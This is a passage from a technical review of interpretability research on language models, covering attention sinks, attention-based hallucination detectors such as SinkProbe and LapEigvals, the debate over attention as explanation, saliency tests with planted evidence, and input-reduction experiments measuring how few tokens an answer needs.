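Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run models on endless conversations. To save memory, they limited Llama-2-13B's attention to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's predictions depended on having tokens in those positions but very little on which tokens they were.

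One explanation for why attention collects on the first tokens is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. When no token is relevant, the head must still put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. This does little harm if those tokens have small value vectors, since the head then adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head has little effect by default and a strong effect after an apostrophe.

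Barbero and colleagues also explain why a model benefits from so many inactive heads. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. Some of that difference may come from the model being unused to prompts without the marker. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the marker can substantially degrade models that learned to rely on it.

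The sink isn't always the first token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence marker, similar to the end-of-sentence token in translation. In the models with ordinary attention, the marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of tests.

### Sink scores and graph eigenvalues

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe on these tokens. For each head, the sink score of token *i* is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens:

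*s*ᵢ = Σᵤ *a*ᵤᵢ / (*T* − *i* + 1)

where *u* runs from *i* to *T*. (The published formula divides by *T* − *i*, which would leave the last token without a score.) SinkProbe keeps the *k* highest scores from each head and feeds them to a logistic regression. Sorting the scores discards the information about which token each one belongs to.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier detector, LapEigvals, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. They treat a head's attention as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links. They hypothesize that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information, which the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian can reveal. The Laplacian is the matrix *D* − *A*, where *A* holds the attention weights and *D* has the sink scores on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

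No token can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal of this matrix is zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries:

λᵢ = *s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢᵢ

Each eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus the weight the token gives itself. Suppose a text has only three tokens:

| | Opening marker | "lit" | "1871" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the opening marker | 1 | – | – |
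| Weights from "lit" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Weights from "1871" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sink score | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |

The SinkProbe paper takes this relationship as evidence that LapEigvals implicitly depends on sinks. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion for the most important sink, the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention weight is 1 and its eigenvalue can never be above zero. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, so it will often discard the first token's unless *k* is large enough to keep nearly all of them. It can still detect a sink later in the text, such as a line break that receives more attention than it gives itself. Its features therefore contain information about some sinks, but nobody has shown that its success depends on them.

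### Results

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo). They used five sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD v2, TruthfulQA and HaluEval's question-answering part) and two of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and UMWP). A program checked the GSM8K answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the others with reference answers, so the labels record whether an answer is wrong.

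One of the detectors they compared it with comes from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025). The detector turns each attention weight *w* into a distance of 1 − *w* and finds the shortest network that connects every answer token to the prompt. For example, if an answer token's strongest link to the prompt has a weight of 0.7, connecting that token adds at most 0.3 to the total length.

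SinkProbe's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.90 and was the highest in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations. The averages in the table cover 27 of these combinations, leaving out Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where the stated gain was 1%.

| Detector | What it measures in each head | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SinkProbe | Average weight each token receives | 0.82 |
| Lookback ratio | Attention on the prompt compared with the answer | 0.81 |
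| Topological divergence | Strongest links between answer and prompt | 0.81 |
| LapEigvals | Weight received minus weight on itself | 0.80 |
| AttnLogDet | Average logarithm of the weight each token gives itself | 0.79 |
| AttnEigvals | Largest weights that tokens give themselves | 0.78 |
| AttentionScore | Same as AttnLogDet, but combined over heads without training | 0.70 |

SinkProbe leads the next two detectors by only 0.01, while the standard deviation of its results across test splits was as high as 0.06. SinkProbe, LapEigvals and AttnEigvals also had a small advantage, because the researchers tried up to nine values of *k* and reported the best. More tellingly, AttnLogDet comes within 0.03 of SinkProbe, although it uses only the weight each token gives itself. The two measures are related, because attention to a sink leaves less for the token itself, but a detector evidently doesn't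 need to measure sinks directly.

LapEigvals had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.89 in its original study, which covered three models and six sets of questions. It had the best result in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, but the comparison included only detectors based on self-attention. Detectors trained on one set of questions transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, whichever features they used.

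### Which sinks predict wrong answers

The highest sink score in a head almost always belonged to a token in the prompt, usually the opening marker. This score alone was informative, but SinkProbe improved markedly as *k* rose from 2 to 5. The lower a token ranked, the more often it was in the model's answer, particularly on GSM8K. The most frequent top-ranked tokens were mainly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers, for both correct and wrong answers.

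Some of the apparent sinks in the answer may not be real sinks. Few later tokens can attend to a token near the end of the text, and the last token's score is just the weight it gives itself. In the three-token example, "1871" has the second-highest score even though no other token attends to it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* avoids this by considering only tokens with at least an eighth of the text after them, whereas SinkProbe's definition includes every token. If self-attention at the end of an answer contributes to SinkProbe's performance, that would help explain why AttnLogDet does nearly as well.

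According to the abstract, the classifier also relies more on sinks with large value vectors. Such sinks would be quite different from the opening marker in the apostrophe head, because a sink with a large value vector changes the text's representation at every position that attends to it. But the main evidence for this reliance is indirect. For Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz measured how much larger the heads' outputs were for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference peaked in the middle layers, where the classifier's coefficients were also largest, though the two diverged in some other layers. A head's output depends on its attention weights as well as its value vectors, so this agreement can't establish that the value vectors are responsible. The researchers say it doesn't imply causality.

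### Idle heads, memory and earlier layers

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz interpret sinks as a sign that the model has moved from attention spread over the input to "compressed, prior-dominated computation", meaning that it relies on what it learned in training instead of the input text. Their experiments don't test this. Most of the factual questions come without a document, so a model has to answer from memory whether its answer is right or wrong. SQuAD questions normally come with passages, but the models probably never saw them, since the paper lists this set as "rc.nocontext" and the models got between 76% and 82% of the answers wrong.

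*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* doesn't report whether wrong answers have higher sink scores overall. Its importance figures add up the absolute values of the classifier's coefficients, which hides the direction of the relationship. A sink score also averages over the whole text, so it can't show whether attention gets trapped on specific words "right before" a model hallucinates, as the paper's lay summary claims.

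Bazarova and colleagues provide better evidence about answers that should be based on a source, and it suggests that some heads are idle when an answer is unsupported. Their detector averages the divergence over at most ten heads, selected using a small number of labelled answers. These heads often attended strongly to the first token in hallucinated answers, and less strongly in supported ones. Many of them were copying heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current words. When there is no earlier occurrence, they default to the first token.

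Using only the four strongest copying heads and no labelled examples, Bazarova and colleagues obtained an AUROC for Llama-2-7B of 0.89 on conversational questions about a passage and 0.62 on questions from RAGTruth. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.77 and 0.66. These results are puzzling because the first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it should shorten the network and make a hallucinated answer look better supported. Perhaps supported answers have even stronger links to the words they copy.

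An idle copying head shows only that the model isn't copying. In the lighthouse history, a copying head could find "3 May 1871". But it might attend to the first token for both "91 years" and "Scotland", although the history supports only "91 years".

A late head could also attend to a sink because heads in the middle of the model have already copied the lighting date to the position where the answer begins. The attention in that later layer then looks the same as if the model had never used the date.

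A related idea is that the sink itself holds the information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as a "staging area" where the model leaves information to collect later. The first token of an ordinary text model can't serve this purpose because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, it can't receive information from any other token. Its vector is the same whether the lighthouse history or a recipe follows it. However, a line break at the end of a paragraph could hold a summary of that paragraph. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, cites work arguing that sinks in those models carry global information that shapes the output.

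The experiments don't rule out any of the three explanations in general. They show that some heads are idle when they attend to a sink, but not that the model as a whole is relying on memory. One way to distinguish the explanations is to block attention to the source in the late layers only, and then in all layers. If the answer changes only when attention is blocked in all layers, the earlier layers had already moved the evidence. If it never changes, the model probably didn't need the source.

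### Separating sink mass from spread

If a sink's value vector is close to zero, the effect of the sink on a head is easy to describe. Let *m* be the sink mass, the weight on the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is then approximately

(1 − *m*) · Σⱼ *w̃*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

where the sum leaves out the sink and *w̃*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ/(1 − *m*) are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The rescaled weights determine what the head reads, and 1 − *m* works like a volume control.

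A measure of spread over all tokens mixes these two things up. With a single sink, the measure that Ostmeier and colleagues use becomes

1 − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ² = 1 − *m*² − (1 − *m*)² Σⱼ *w̃*ⱼ²

With a sink mass of 0.8, the result is 0.32 if the rest of the weight is on one token, and it stays below 0.36 however widely the rest is spread. With a sink mass of 0.7, it lies between 0.42 and 0.51. A small change in sink mass therefore affects the result more than any change in how the head distributes its remaining weight. The broader attention that Ostmeier and colleagues found in wrong answers could be partly due to a lower sink mass. Van Dijk's finding that the most concentrated heads were even more concentrated in wrong answers could be partly due to heads that put most of their weight on the first token. Neither finding would then be much evidence of how many source tokens an answer rests on.

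It would be better to report the sink mass on its own, then the share of the remaining attention that goes to the source, and then the spread over the source tokens after rescaling. Rescaling, however, gives nearly idle heads as much weight as active ones. Suppose one head puts 0.95 of its attention on the opening marker and 0.05 on "1871", while another puts 0.2 on the marker and 0.4 on each of two years. Without the marker, their effective numbers of tokens are 1 and 2, for a mean of 1.5. Weighting each head by 1 − *m* gives 1.94, which is closer to the second head's value because most of the attention outside the marker comes from that head.

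A high sink score isn't enough to identify a sink, because every word of an answer might attend to the same piece of evidence. A safer rule would be to exclude a token from the spread calculation only if it collects attention across many unrelated questions and has a small value vector in the attention head being examined. Excluded tokens should stay in the model's input, since removing them could change the answer.

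Some newer models include a learned sink in the softmax that isn't a token, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of this design in which the learned sink absorbed most of the unneeded attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The sink mass would have to include the attention on both.

None of the detector studies discussed here reports how well the spread of attention predicts unsupported answers both with and without the sinks. Researchers could calculate the spread both ways from the same saved attention weights, without running the model again. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to change what models write. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes methods that move attention away from sinks and reduce hallucinations in models that take images. Those methods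 suggest that sinks can draw attention away from useful input, but they don't show whether supported answers use more or less of the source.

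## Tests of whether attention and saliency scores show real dependence

Even without attention sinks, an attention head can concentrate on a few tokens while the answer depends on many others. Researchers have tested for this by changing attention weights to see whether the output changes, and by planting evidence in a text so that they know which tokens the answer should depend on. Some of them call attribution scores "saliency scores".

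### Changing attention without changing the answer

The best-known dispute about attention concerns models that are now obsolete. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then applied a single layer of attention to the resulting vectors. The models classified film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answered questions about short texts, and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

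Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights in two ways while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For example, one model classified a film review as negative with its attention mainly on "waste", in "what a waste of time". They found weights that focused on "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

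Shuffling helps test whether concentrated attention matters because it moves the weights to other words without changing how concentrated they are. Jain and Wallace found many texts where attention was highly concentrated but shuffling made little difference. An exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling changed the output considerably, probably because a few words reliably identify these cases. Very different weights that gave nearly the same output were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was concentrated.

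Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so a real model wouldn't produce weights chosen separately for each text. An average film review in one dataset has 179 tokens, so the search for alternative weights can adjust 179 values to match a single output number. They therefore trained complete models to give the same outputs as the originals with different attention weights. They also trained models with equal weights on all words, and used the weights from various models to guide a simple model that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores.

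| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, trained to differ | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, from the normal model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
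| Simple, from a model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, so they contain real information about which words matter. Weights from models trained to differ were much worse guides on three of the four. This comparison is a little harsh, because those weights came from more extreme models than the ones in the third row, and the extreme diabetes model's own F1 had dropped to 0.69.

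But the third row also supports Jain and Wallace, since models with quite different attention performed as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this as a reason not to treat attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. Across these models, attention stayed similar for the review sentences but varied almost arbitrarily for the records of patients without diabetes.

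The models with equal weights are the most direct test of whether a classifier needs concentrated attention. On two further datasets of news articles, their F1 was only 0.004 and 0.008 lower. A concentrated attention map can't show that those classifications needed concentrated attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter set both datasets aside.

These results may apply less well to answers that depend on a particular passage. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had a much larger effect when the models answered questions about CNN news articles. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tested their training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method did not produce different attention. This could also reflect a weakness of the method. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues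 that making a new model reproduce the original's mistakes severely limits the alternatives it can find.

### Mixing across layers

Jain and Wallace also compared attention with the effect of removing each word. In the recurrent networks, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. The correlation was about 0.375 higher in a simple model that processes each word separately. They suggest that attention is misleading in recurrent networks because the vector at each word can contain information from all the others.

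The vectors in a large language model also mix information, and they do so at every layer. Suppose a two-layer model answers a question about how long keepers lived in the lighthouse, and the answer depends equally on ten tokens of the history. In the first layer, a head at the question mark gives each of these tokens a weight of 0.1. In the second layer, a head at the position where the answer begins puts all its weight on the question mark. The second head has an effective number of tokens of 1, and its source share is zero because the question mark isn't part of the history, even though the answer depends on ten source tokens.

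One can follow the information back by multiplying the weights along each path:

weight of token *j* = Σₖ *a*⁽²⁾ₖ *a*⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ

Here *a*⁽²⁾ₖ is the second-layer weight on position *k*, and *a*⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ is the first-layer weight from position *k* to token *j*. Each of the ten tokens gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the effective number is 10.

Attention in a single layer can also make concentrated evidence look broad. If ten positions each attend only to "1871" in the first layer, and the answer position attends equally to those ten in the second, attention in the second layer looks broad, but all the path weight falls on "1871", so the effective number of input tokens is 1.

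Multiplying weights still ignores the size of the value vectors. If one of ten equally weighted tokens has a vector nine times as long as each of the others, it provides half of the total length, and the effective number calculated from the contributions is 6 instead of 10. Multiplying weights also ignores feed-forward blocks, which can change the information a token carries even when the attention weights are identical. After the question mark has collected information from ten tokens, a feed-forward block might pass on only the part that came from one of them. It might also add something the model learned in training, such as an association between "MacDonald" and Scotland.

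### Learning which heads to use

Individual attention weights can mislead, but a suitable combination of heads can predict dependence quite well. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced a method called AT2 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. In their example of the problem, the small model Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. As the model listed the distances of his three goals, one head attended to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

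AT2 learns a coefficient θₖ for each head *k* and scores source *i* by

scoreᵢ = Σₖ θₖ *A*ₖ(*i*)

where *A*ₖ(*i*) is the head's total attention on that source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A source can be a token or a longer piece of text. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, blocking attention to a random half or so of the source tokens each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the probability of the original answer, after converting it to log-odds. This takes 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

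One test of AT2 removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Another measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. The tests covered two models summarizing news and answering questions about documents, and a third model answering from its own written reasoning. AT2 consistently outperformed the plain average of attention and a measure based on gradients. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate predictor to many removals for every answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

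AT2's success may help explain ClinTrace's uneven results, since ClinTrace gives every attention head equal weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaged attention identified sources well for some models and very badly for others. A simple experiment would be to replace the average in ClinTrace with learned coefficients.

AT2 has two limitations that affect measurements of concentration. It adds up the effects of separate tokens, so it can't represent the effect of two tokens that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model chooses. If a model gives "1871" a probability of 0.5 and "1964" a probability of 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both dates. Its attention would then be spread over more tokens than those that support the answer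 it gives.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains a similar predictor for a model that takes images, but uses only examples where the final answer was correct. A predictor trained this way might misjudge how much wrong answers depend on the input, and those are the answers a detector of unsupported answers has to find.

### Planted evidence

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested saliency scores on questions where the evidence was known. They planted a made-up sentence, such as one saying that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", in a long text about other things, and then asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated a score for each input token's contribution to the answer. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions,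 the planted sentence and the question. The rest falls on text that should be irrelevant.

They tested seven existing methods, including AT2 and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. All seven put more than half of the score on irrelevant text, mostly on punctuation, sentence boundaries and common words such as "the". The table gives their averages for Llama-2-7B, excluding attention rollout. The last two columns, derived from the hit ratios, give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

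| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input × gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
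| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO, the proposed correction | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the drop in longer texts as a collapse in accuracy, which is fair for the two gradient methods but not for AT2. The gradient methods hardly separate relevant from irrelevant tokens at 4,000 tokens, while AT2 separates them slightly better than it does in the shorter text. AT2's hit ratio falls because the small scores on irrelevant tokens add up to more when there are 3,925 of them instead of 925. With Mistral-7B, its hit ratio fell from 20% at 1,000 tokens to 6% at 10,000, even though the average relevant token's score rose from 3.3 to 8.2 times that of an irrelevant one.

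The hit ratio doesn't measure spread. At 4,000 tokens, AT2 puts 93% of its score on irrelevant text. The effective number of tokens would be about 3,850 if that 93% were spread evenly, but close to 1 if it were all on one full stop. The test also can't distinguish a method that scores only "Yin" from one that spreads its score over all 75 relevant tokens. A method that put its whole score on the instructions would have a perfect hit ratio. Attention that collects on the opening marker might too, if the marker counts as part of the instructions.

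The proposed correction, ABO, came from an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one text. The model preferred the first, "Yin". When the researchers increased its attention to the second, "Vin", the probability of that answer rose from about 14% to 40% and overtook "Yin". ABO adds an adjustable number αᵢ to the attention scores for each token *i*, before the softmax and in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that minimize

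−log *p*(answer) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards a higher probability for the answer. The second penalizes large adjustments. Here σ maps each αᵢ to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tokens with the largest adjustments count as the most important. ABO roughly doubled the hit ratio of the best existing method at 1,000 tokens and nearly tripled it at 4,000, but even then 81% of the score was on irrelevant text.

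ABO also did better when Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what was left. With 95% of the tokens removed, accuracy was 51% using ABO and 36% using AT2. With half removed, all the methods did almost equally well, and even gradient size, which had barely beaten equal scores in the longer planted texts, gave 80%, compared with 46% for equal scores. The two tests used different models and texts, but a method can apparently rank tokens well enough to discard half a document while still giving irrelevant tokens far too much of the total score.

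### Correct rankings with the wrong spread

This would also explain how AT2 can predict removal effects well and still have a low hit ratio. Suppose an answer depends on only one token, and a method gives that token a score of 10 and each of 100 irrelevant tokens a score of 0.3. If each token has a 50% chance of being removed and the effects are additive, the correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.96. But three quarters of the total score goes to the irrelevant tokens, and the effective number *e*ᴴ is 55 instead of 1.

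A method can also make dependence look narrower than it is. Suppose the true effects of three tokens are 4, 2 and 1, which gives an effective number of 2.6. If the method scores them 100, 10 and 1, it ranks every combination of the tokens correctly, so the rank correlation is perfect, but the effective number for its scores is only 1.4.

Some methods build a degree of sharpness or blur into their scores. ABO's penalty is meant to leave few tokens with high scores, so its concentration depends partly on λ. It may also depend on when the search stops, because lowering every αᵢ by the same amount reduces the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the published formula doesn't pick out a single best set of values. By contrast, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, consider the softmax weights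 too sharply peaked, so their method, Grad-ELLM, replaces them with a rescaled version. A difference in entropy between ABO and Grad-ELLM scores would therefore partly reflect their designers' preferences.

Huang and Chan also come closest to testing spread. They examine an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then measures how much the output changes. A method with high average scores keeps more of the text, and can look more accurate for that reason alone. To correct this, they raise every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected fraction π of the tokens:

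(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of tokens. By repeating the test at different values of π, they can see whether a small part of the input is enough to reproduce the output. No method was best at this for both models and all tasks. A companion test removes the high-scoring tokens instead, and Grad-ELLM did well on it.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the spread of the scores. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 would keep 45% of the tokens and have an effective number of 3.5. To keep 25%, α has to be about 2.2, which changes the scores to roughly 0.79, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07 and lowers the effective number to 2.1. The test shows how well a method performs after this adjustment, so it doesn't show whether the original spread was right.

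Agreement between attribution methods wouldn't show that their scores reflect real dependence either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) compared attribution scores with measured effects for features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. The methods' scores correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. Xie studied internal features rather than input tokens, but token-level methods could also share errors.

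None of these tests checks whether the effective number of tokens in a map matches the number an answer needs. Researchers could extend Zhang and colleagues' design to do this by writing questions that require one, three or ten planted facts of equal length and checking whether the effective number rises in proportion.

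## Removing tokens to see how few an answer needs

Researchers can count the input tokens an answer needs by removing some and checking whether the answer stays the same. They do this in two ways, which can give different counts for the same answer.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A set of tokens is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when it sees only those tokens. A token is necessary if the model stops giving the answer when only that token is missing. Both definitions need a threshold τ for the probability *f* of the original answer, for example 0.5:

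- *S* is sufficient if *f*(only *S*) ≥ τ
- *i* is necessary if *f*(everything except *i*) < τ

Suppose the lighthouse history gives the date twice, in "The lamp was first lit on 3 May 1871" and "Its first night of service was 3 May 1871". The model assigns the date a probability of 0.95 if the input contains at least one of these sentences and 0.05 if it contains neither. Each sentence is sufficient but not necessary, so removing only one leaves the probability at 0.95. This is why removing one piece at a time misses repeated evidence. By contrast, each of the three facts behind the answer "91 years" is necessary, and none is sufficient.

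Neither test shows whether the tokens support the answer. In the original history, the date is both sufficient and necessary for the answer "3 May 1871", which it supports. "MacDonald" is probably also both sufficient and necessary for the answer "Scotland", even though the name doesn't support that answer.

### Fragments that keep the answer

The strongest experimental reason to distrust answers that depend on only a few tokens comes from models that are now obsolete. Feng, Wallace and colleagues introduced a procedure called input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). It repeatedly deletes the word that appears least important based on the gradient, as long as the model's answer stays the same. They tried several deletion orders at once to find even shorter fragments.

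The tests covered three models. One found answers in a passage (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI), and one answered questions about images (VQA). Tokens were removed only from the question or the second sentence, while the passage, the first sentence and the image were left complete.

In one passage, Nikola Tesla uses John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In another example, the model correctly labeled "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a sentence about a man and a woman dancing in the street. When only "dancing" was left, it still chose "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71, although the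 man and woman in that sentence are dancing.

Feng and colleagues also asked crowd workers to answer 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, using either the full text or the fragment. The SNLI figures for people are averages over the three labels, and the SQuAD figures are F1 scores.

| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, fragment | Words left after extra training | People, new fragment |
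|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81% | 32% | 5.0 | 52% |
| SNLI | 1.5 | 69% | 47% | 2.2 | 49% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76% | 41% | 2.9 | 52% |

The workers also compared each fragment with a fragment of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the model's fragment between 42% and 62% of the time, so the model's fragments looked almost random to them.

The procedure never lets the model's answer change, whether that answer is correct or wrong, so accuracy on these fragments is the same as on the full inputs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be confident without adequate evidence, but not that wrong answers need fewer words than correct ones.

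Deleting words from the question also reveals little about how many words of a document an answer needs, since the SQuAD model always had the whole passage. One passage covers where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, and the model kept choosing Stanford University, the right answer, although the question no longer identified a team. The model might choose that place for any question about practising.

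### Whether shortened inputs are a fair test

One objection is that nobody trains a model on questions like "did", so its behaviour on such inputs may have little to do with how it handles complete ones. With the full question, the model might use "Tesla", "spend" and "money" to find the right phrase. With only "did", it might output a default guess that happens to be the same phrase. The fragment would then be sufficient, although the original answer depended on much more of the question.

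Feng and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute the results to the models' overconfidence on unusual inputs. They trained the models further to be uncertain about the fragments, which produced the last two columns of the table. The SQuAD model then needed more than twice as many words to keep its answer, yet its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after). The number of words a model needs can therefore change greatly with little change in its accuracy.

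Unfamiliar inputs are probably only part of the explanation. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the SNLI fragments to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Both models may have learned the same shortcuts from the dataset. Other researchers had already found that SNLI's second sentences contain clues that let a model predict the label without reading the first.

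### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a more systematic search. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features (words or pixels) that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when everything else is masked. They mask a word by replacing its vector with an average one. The search works as follows:

1. Mask the word whose loss lowers the model's confidence least, and repeat until no words are left.
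2. Starting with the words that lasted longest, restore them one by one until confidence reaches the threshold.
3. Set this subset aside, mask it, and search the remaining words for another.
4. Stop when the remaining words no longer produce the decision.

The search finds subsets that don't overlap, which distinguishes repeated evidence from evidence that works only in combination. The search finds two subsets when either of two sentences is enough for the decision, and one subset containing both when the model needs both. If the model would reach the same decision with every word masked, the search finds no subsets.

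Carter and colleagues applied the search to models that predict ratings from beer reviews. One review contained three separate subsets, each enough for a high rating of the beer's aroma. Many subsets were short but sensible, such as "smell amazing wonderful", so needing only three words didn't indicate a guess. The sentences a human annotator had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough to preserve the model's prediction. A reader who checks only the sentences that look relevant may therefore miss part of what the model used.

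Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) turned to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They kept the most important 5% of the pixels in small images from the CIFAR-10 collection and blanked out the rest. The models classified these remnants as accurately as the full images, and with slightly more confidence, although people could not recognize anything in them.

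Carter and colleagues also addressed the objection about unnatural inputs. They trained new models only on remnants, so that such images were no longer unusual, and tested them on remnants of other images. Accuracy was almost as high as with full images. But the pixels in each remnant had been selected to preserve the original model's prediction, so their positions may have revealed that prediction. Consistent with this, one model correctly classified 94.8% of the remnants selected with it, but three other models correctly classified only 26% to 29% of them. One of the three differed from the first model only in its random starting values.

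Carter and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, and report that misclassifications often depend on smaller subsets of pixels and that the size of the subset often indicates whether the classification is correct. Of these experiments, theirs gives the most direct support for distrusting answers that depend on few inputs. But an image classifier must always choose from a fixed set of classes, and choosing the wrong class isn't the same as making a claim that a document doesn't support.

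### Random removals and a linear fit

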